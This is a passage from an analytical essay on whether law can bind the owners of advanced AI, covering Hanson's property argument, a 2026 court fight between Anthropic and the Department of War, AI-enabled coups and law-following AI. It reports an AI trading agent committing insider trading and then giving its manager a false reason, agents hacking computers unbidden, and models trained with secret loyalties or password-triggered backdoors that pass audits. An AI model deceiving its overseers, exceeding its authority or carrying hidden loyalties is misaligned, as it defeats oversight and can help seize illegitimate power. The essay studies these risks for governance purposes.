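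Hanson saw part of this danger, since he preferred that any robots able to vote would vote like most other voters. But sharing a law with someone gives little protection if that person can rewrite it. Under the owners argument, the oxygen vote counts as shaping the law rather than defying it.

One commenter therefore wanted people to have rights to air, food, shelter and health care instead of relying on property, and a single world government to enforce those rights. Another answered that a single government would be a single point of failure. A guaranteed right to air would block the oxygen vote, but only until the machines had enough votes to repeal it. Someone replying on the blog admitted that nobody could offer a guarantee, so people had to choose the most reliable of several unreliable approaches.

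The post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* agrees with Hanson that it does not matter if a neighbour prefers croquet, but argues that trading with a machine would be worth far less than having one whose deepest wish was to please you. Even if Hanson's plan worked perfectly, people would get only what they could pay for. Hanson could answer that shared values are better but much harder to achieve, whereas property law already exists.

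*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of fields. It reviews Hanson's plan as one of the legal and economic controls, which would give AGIs a place in society and reasons to respect its rules, but leaves it off the list of most promising ideas. For the medium term, that list includes regulation of the people who build AGIs. For the long term, the survey favors AGIs that learn human values or have minds built like human ones, although Hanson had wanted people to worry less about values.

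The survey is mostly about machines that do harm even when their owners mean well. But Sotala and Yampolskiy also note that automation could move ever more wealth and power to the owners of AGIs. Hanson's argument applies to those owners too, and in one way it applies better, because they depend on one another for computing power, and on lenders and chip suppliers. They would therefore want courts to enforce their contracts for a long time. But this dependence gives them no reason to keep laws that only protect other people, such as limits on pollution or a tax on their profits.

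### Anthropic against the Department of War

A 2026 court case tests these theories in a dispute where an AI company was the weaker side. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

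The facts come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

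Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures that month. She wrote that the department could simply have stopped using Claude if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges gave more weight to the department's choice of AI during a war than to one company's financial losses.

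The final rulings also reached opposite outcomes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how much the result depended on the statutes' wording.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Whether bad motive matters | Yes | No |
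| Free speech | The government punished criticism | A contract dispute caused the ban |
| Right to a hearing | Anthropic should have had one first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The government, by two votes to one |

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulated" should cover only deceptive or subversive conduct. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. National Law Review notes that the ruling might also cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

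The two rulings leave the department free to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it can't make those contractors boycott Anthropic in the rest of their business. Lin had never said that the department must buy Claude, so the defeat in California took away some of the department's power to punish without limiting its choice of what to buy. The law restrained the government only where Congress had written narrowly. Broader statutes gave it most of what it wanted, and a government whose statutes are broad enough rarely needs to defy the law.

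The California ruling fits Thompson's view better than Thrasymachus's, since a single judge overruled the president. Because the department claimed a legal power, it had to file its reasons. It filed a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three measures, then backed away from the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Even he agrees that the government cannot end a judge's review by invoking "national security".

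Allies matter in Weingast's theory, and Anthropic found many. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting for themselves. But filing a brief costs much less than turning down a defence contract. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, force a developer to work for him, or do without their AI. No statute specifies when a company may refuse a lawful military use of its AI, so competitors had no shared rule to defend.

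The department's need for Claude gave Anthropic some protection, as Holmes would expect. The department kept negotiating after blacklisting the company, and told it "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. The company could also afford to lose a $200 million defence agreement, since its reported value had passed $900 billion by the time of the Washington ruling. A small supplier might have signed within the three days.

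In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

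The dispute is weak evidence about whether law can bind Anthropic, which is itself an owner of AI. But it gives AI companies a selfish reason to want strong courts. A company that helped weaken judges to escape regulation would have nobody to turn to when the government tried to take its models.

### When law binds the strong

In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over tapes of his conversations. Nixon commanded the military and the court had no troops to enforce its order, but he said the same day that he would comply. The tapes led him to resign about two weeks later. If he had refused to hand them over, he would almost certainly have lost the support of the Republican senators whose votes he needed to survive an impeachment trial.

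Nixon needed people who could refuse to help him, and he could not replace them in time. They would all have known if he had defied the court, because the order was public and left little to interpret. Each senator could also expect others to desert Nixon. The law is much weaker when any of these conditions is missing. The defence department could replace Anthropic, at least in part. The Cherokee had a clear ruling in their favour, but President Jackson did not need their help, and too few of the people he did need were willing to abandon him over it.

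The size of the prize matters too. In Weingast's game, a ruler who robs one group gets 3 and a ruler who respects the limits gets 1. If a successful robbery is worth G to him, he holds back only when the chance of united resistance is above

1 − 1/G

which is 2/3 when G is 3. If control of a superintelligence made G equal to 100, the chance would have to be above 99%. Institutions that are strong enough to stop a president from hiding tapes might not stop one who expected to rule for ever.

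But a larger prize for the ruler can also mean a larger loss for everyone else. Suppose that a ruler who robs B this year will then be strong enough to rob both groups every year. A would now give up 1 to protect 6 a year, instead of an average of 3, so it should be more willing to fight. But A would have to recognise in time that this robbery was different from the earlier ones, and the ruler would have good reason to deny it.

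## Whether advanced AI would free its owners from the need to obey

The strongest case for premise 4, that whatever has made powerful people obey the law will stop doing so, is that AI could do the jobs of the people who can refuse. Nixon gave up his tapes because he needed the support of senators who could desert him. Generals need soldiers and companies need engineers, who can also refuse to work.

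### Twenty people who can refuse

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Their positions gave them formal command of all the force they needed. But officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

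Suppose that an unlawful order needs 20 people, each of whom will comply with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. These are obedient people, but between them they stop the order seven times out of eight. If machines that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to

0.9^2 = 0.81

or 81%.

| People the order still needs | Chance that it succeeds |
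|---|---|
| 20 | 12% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 0 | 100% |

Most of the danger comes from the later replacements. Replacing the first ten people raises the order's chance of success by 23 percentage points, and replacing the next eight raises it by another 46.

People who face the same order tend to decide alike, because they hear the same news and watch one another. If all 20 always made the same choice, the order would succeed 90% of the time, and replacing 18 of them with machines would make no difference. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose that half of all unlawful orders look respectable and each person obeys them with probability 0.99, while the other half look outrageous and each person obeys them with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9. Overall, the machines would raise the chance of success from about 42% to 82%, a much smaller increase than if people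 decided independently. For the outrageous orders alone, they would raise it from about 1.5% to 66%.

The calculation also assumes that nobody can replace a person who refuses. In October 1973 Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening. If a ruler can replace each refuser once, the chance of filling any one post with somebody who complies is 0.99, and the chance of filling all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. That is almost exactly the same gain as from the 18 machines. However, the resignations caused such anger that Congress began to consider impeachment. A ruler who had already replaced those officials with software would have avoided the resignations.

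### A coup, a curse and a slow decline

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could help a few people seize power. A leader could have AI systems built to be openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that was exceptionally good at skills such as hacking, strategy or weapons design.

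In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Hadshar explained how a secret loyalty might spread. The head of an AI company tells its systems, which by then do much of the research, to train the next generation to serve him without anyone else noticing. That generation trains its successor in the same way. If the company is far ahead of its rivals, the army and the ministries buy its systems. Years later he can order those systems to ignore certain commands and obey his.

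A head of state could openly insist that the government's AI obey him personally instead of the constitution, and let it replace the officials who might have objected. If he later cancelled an election, much of the government's workforce would comply.

Hadshar points out that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run Amazon now needs a great many people to cooperate, which limits how repugnant the project can be. She also expects AI to make money easier to turn into labour. A billionaire who wants 100,000 skilled and loyal workers has to find, persuade and manage them. With good enough AI, he could buy computing power and make copies of it instead.

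In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe a danger that could arise without anyone conspiring. They model it on the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Like Holmes, they argue that citizens have bargaining power because leaders need workers and soldiers. If AI did the work, powerful people would have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, or to care whether anyone else could get a fair hearing in court.

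Kuwait gets most of its government revenue from oil and does not tax wages. In May 2024 its emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. But Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. Its example suggests that institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are already strong. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because oil did not replace Norwegian workers, and the state still needed nurses, soldiers and taxpayers.

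*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any sudden leap in AI and without anyone wanting it. In its account, people keep economies and states serving human needs deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because neither can work without their participation. Pay for labour accounts for about 60% of American national income, so a business that wants customers needs people to have jobs.

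In their account, a company replaces workers with AI because its competitors are doing so. It then uses the profits to lobby for rules that make it easier to replace more workers. Governments that keep human officials and soldiers fall behind governments that replace them with AI. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and the legal system becomes too complicated for people to use. This could happen even if every AI system did what its developer intended.

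These three dangers have different consequences for law. The leader of a coup breaks the law, so arresting him in time would stop the coup. Under the intelligence curse, the powerful may obey every statute while the public loses the means to demand better ones, so there would be nobody to arrest. Drago and Laine expect the powerful to stay in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think power might pass to the AI systems. If that happened, the owners argument would be wrong, because the owners, like the public, would have lost the power to shape the law.

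The intelligence curse could also give AI's owners leverage over the government. If a handful of AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, the government would need them as it once needed its workers. Ministers would hesitate to enforce a law that might drive the companies abroad.

### What owners would still need

A company that tried to seize power would have rivals with AI of their own, and those rivals would have good reason to help the government stop it, much as Weingast's second group of citizens has reason to defend the first. Their help would be worth less if that company had a long lead, and Hadshar expects large gaps between developers even without an intelligence explosion. She also describes a future in which many AI-powered organisations survive and keep one another in check while elections cease to matter. In that future, competition would protect the owners of AI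 but not necessarily anyone else.

Owners also depend on supplies. A data centre needs constant electricity, and a utility can cut it off. A company with generators on its own site, like xAI, still has to buy gas. As long as people run the power grid, a company that openly defied the courts would take an enormous risk. Other supplies offer less protection. Chips, for example, last for years, so a chipmaker's boycott would do little to stop a coup that lasted three days. These dependencies do little to restrain a government, which can usually take control of the grid.

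AI may also spread too slowly to free owners from the need to obey soon. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its present level. Armies and courts change their methods slowly, and many jobs would need capable robots as well as software. On the figures above, an order that still needed ten people would fail about two times in three. However, a plotter would need to automate only the posts that mattered to the plot, and the risk Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from a slow spread.

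In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that their account leaves out resistance. It includes plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse and none that reduces it, as if people would not organise against their own decline. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so people might lose their influence in one place and keep it in another.

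The Luddites lost after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. Those soldiers might have changed sides, and such a possibility gives people some protection against the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this protection by taking over surveillance and much of the fighting. AI could also weaken strikes, which hurt only employers who need the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, before most people feel much need for it.

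Governments could use AI to enforce the law against the owners of AI. Kolt suggests that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could detect fraud and tax evasion. In Becker's terms, this would raise the chance of a penalty at little cost. If AI did the work of a million tax inspectors, rich companies might obey tax law better than they do now.

But a government with that much AI is an owner too, and somebody has to hold it to the law. Kolt warns that near-perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience, and that people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before any court heard them. The companies that built the government's AI agents might also direct them to overlook certain offences. Government AI therefore makes it less likely that companies could defy the law, but more likely that a government could.

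### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If machines are going to replace people who can refuse orders, the obvious remedy is to build machines that do the same. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed this in a 2022 post, *Law-Following AI 1*. He defined a law-following AI as one designed to comply rigorously with a defined set of human laws, as if it were a person subject to them, whether or not the person it worked for wanted it to.

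*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should have to obey the core of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to its employer only within those limits. Earlier scholars had imagined translating a few laws into computer code, which is slow and works badly for words like "reasonable", but today's AI systems can read the statutes directly.

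The idea now belongs to a wider field called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and others, defines the field as designing AI to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues summarised the discussion in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), without claiming that the participants agreed.

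Suppose an official tells the AI system that manages driving licences to cancel the licence of everyone who attended a protest. A law-following system would look up the licensing statute, the constitutional right to protest and the relevant court decisions. It would then estimate whether a court would find the cancellations unlawful if a human clerk made them. If they were plainly unlawful, it would refuse. If the law was unclear, it could leave the licences alone and pass the question to a human lawyer or a judge.

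How sure it should be before it refuses depends on what is at stake. Let q be the chance that the order is unlawful, H the harm of carrying out an unlawful order and C the cost of refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less damage on average when

qH > (1 − q)C

which is the same as q > C/(C + H). For a parking permit, H and C might be about equal, and the system should refuse only if the order is more likely unlawful than not. For an order to disconnect parliament's telephones, H might be 99 times C, and a 1% chance that it was unlawful would be enough. A general in a real emergency would find this infuriating, so somebody would have to be available day and night to settle doubtful cases quickly.

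Law-following AI would not have to be perfect to replace what the public had lost. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the 18 people would refuse was

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

So if the machines were copies of one system that refused the order 85% of the time, the order would again have a 12% chance of success.

An AI system that refuses unlawful orders restrains its owner only if the owner asks once. A colonel who refuses an unlawful order will remember it and may tell a newspaper, but an owner can wipe an AI system's memory, reword the order and try again. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. A law-following system therefore needs to keep a record of refused orders that its owner cannot delete, and somebody outside has to read it.

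### What tests show so far

There is little published evidence on how well current models follow the law. Kolt reports that researchers have built tests of whether AI agents commit insider trading, write fraudulent advertisements or infringe copyright. In some cases, telling an agent to comply with the law improves its behaviour. He gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. An owner who wants to break the law will leave that instruction out.

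In 2023 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, ran such a test by having OpenAI's GPT-4 play a share trader in a simulated company. A colleague gave it a secret tip about a merger. The model usually bought the shares, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the agents that broke into other people's computers in 2026 were among the newest available, and nobody had ordered them to.

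Yudkowsky's objection that AI systems often recognise a test applies to these tests too. Kolt adds that more capable systems might break the law in ways people could not detect. He suggests using AI systems to check one another. That would help with the volume of work, but a checker from the same company might have the same secret loyalty.

An auditor can use tests to put a limit on the rate of ordinary failures. If a system carried out 1% of unlawful orders, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Passing all 300 would therefore be good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time on orders like those in the tests. But a system that behaved perfectly until its owner typed a secret password would also pass, so the tests would be almost no help in detecting one.

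### Whether AI should be a legal person

The law generally imposes duties on persons. It could make an AI system a legal person, as it has done with companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could give AI this status, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

Chesterman's main practical worry is that people would use AI systems with legal personhood to avoid liability. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Suppose a trading system with $1,000 in its account causes losses of $50 million. If the system is the legal person responsible, its victims can recover only $1,000 from it, while the company that built it keeps the profits from everything else it has done. Chesterman would rather make the developer keep its code traceable,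 supervise the system strictly and set money aside for possible harm.

He also thinks AI can be useful in business without being a legal person. American law already treats a contract made by a program as its user's. He sees no moral case for making AI a legal person yet, because no system has shown that it is conscious, but he would reconsider if one did.

O'Keefe and colleagues want a narrower rule that gives AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an estate that the heirs have not yet accepted can owe tax. Giving AI systems legal duties might let a court order one to be switched off without proof that anyone had meant it to break the law. But if those duties replaced the owners' liability instead of adding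 to it, they would help owners escape the law.

Kolt describes a proposal that goes further than Chesterman would. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would let AI agents own property and make contracts, so that the agents would gain more from trade than from conflict, a hope close to Hanson's. Kolt replies that companies received similar rights and used them to influence the law in their own favour, and that AI agents might do so faster.

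### Who decides what the machine obeys

The company that trains a law-following system can also train it to make exceptions. At present the rules for a model's behaviour come mostly from documents its developer writes, such as the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Kolt notes that the constitution's absolute rules do not include obeying the law. It does tell Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, though Anthropic can rewrite the document whenever it likes. The constitution gives the same reason for this refusal as this argument does, that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation.

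A legislature could require companies to train their AI models to obey the law, rather than leave that choice to them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that, in principle, every AI model could be required to have a constitution with a compulsory opening section that overrides the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could require the model to obey the law. Inspectors would then need to check that the company had trained the model to match the text. They would need its training records to look for secret loyalties, and a digital fingerprint of the finished model to confirm that the company was running the version they had tested.

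In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose starting with the government's own AI agents and verifying that they will obey the law, even when told not to, before they receive any government power. Starting there would be easier than regulating the whole industry, because a legislature can refuse to pay for a system that fails. But a government that is determined to break the law may use AI agents before they have been verified.

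The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows how relying on law-following AI might go wrong. Such an AI would in principle have satisfied the department's demand for "all lawful uses", since it refuses only unlawful ones. But the two sides could still have disagreed about which uses were lawful. The appeals court in Washington held that training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it. Under that ruling, a company might risk losing its government business if its model refused an order that the department considered lawful. Congress would probably need to protect such refusals explicitly.

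An owner who cannot make a machine break the law may try to change the law instead. O'Keefe's proposal offers little protection against a president whose allies control the legislature, but it would force him to change the law rather than defy it. He would have to win votes in public and persuade judges, which takes time and gives people a chance to object. An AI system could also give the constitution priority over ordinary statutes and ignore any decree that a court had suspended. These safeguards would weaken if AI came to write and interpret the law as well. According to Kolt, Claude models have already written first drafts of parts of the constitution that governs them, at their developer's invitation.

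Gaps in the law are another difficulty. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make the "maximum profit legally". He expected it to find loopholes that nobody else could understand. A system that followed the purpose of the law as well as its wording would exploit fewer loopholes. But it would have to guess at the purpose, and its owner would complain that it was obeying laws nobody had passed.

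An owner can also divide an unlawful plan into lawful tasks. One copy of an AI system lists judges' home addresses, another books vans, and a third changes the locks on a courthouse. A person doing all three jobs might become suspicious, but each copy has only one ordinary task. Kolt expects huge numbers of individually harmless decisions to cause some harm in this way even without a plot. Detecting such harm would require a system that monitored everything the copies did, and whoever controlled that system would have a powerful means of surveillance.

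An AI that follows unjust laws will act unjustly. In February 1851, a crowd in Boston broke into a courtroom and rescued Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped from slavery in Virginia. Federal law required the authorities to send him back, and a law-following AI in control of the courtroom doors would have kept them shut. In a country where the law serves a dictator, law-following AI would serve him too.

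Supporters of law-following AI can reply that the proposal in O'Keefe's 2022 post applies to a defined set of laws, so the AI's designers could leave some out. A critic in the comments on *Law-Following AI 1* argued that an AI that followed human preferences would do anything obviously good anyway. This overlooks the main problem, which is that such an AI may follow only its owner's preferences.

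The other reply is that obeying the law can be a minimum requirement for an AI system. The system could refuse unlawful orders and also decline some lawful ones, just as a clerk in Boston could have resigned without breaking any law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* presents the law as an addition to other ways of making AI safe. But somebody then has to choose which lawful orders the system will decline. If the company chooses, its owners gain a veto over an elected government, and if the government chooses, it is very unlikely to tell the system to disobey its own laws.

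People will have to install whatever rules the machines follow, and a ruler who already has obedient machines has no reason to accept replacements that might refuse him. The time to insist on law-following AI is therefore before the 18 people lose their jobs, while officials can still refuse to install anything else.
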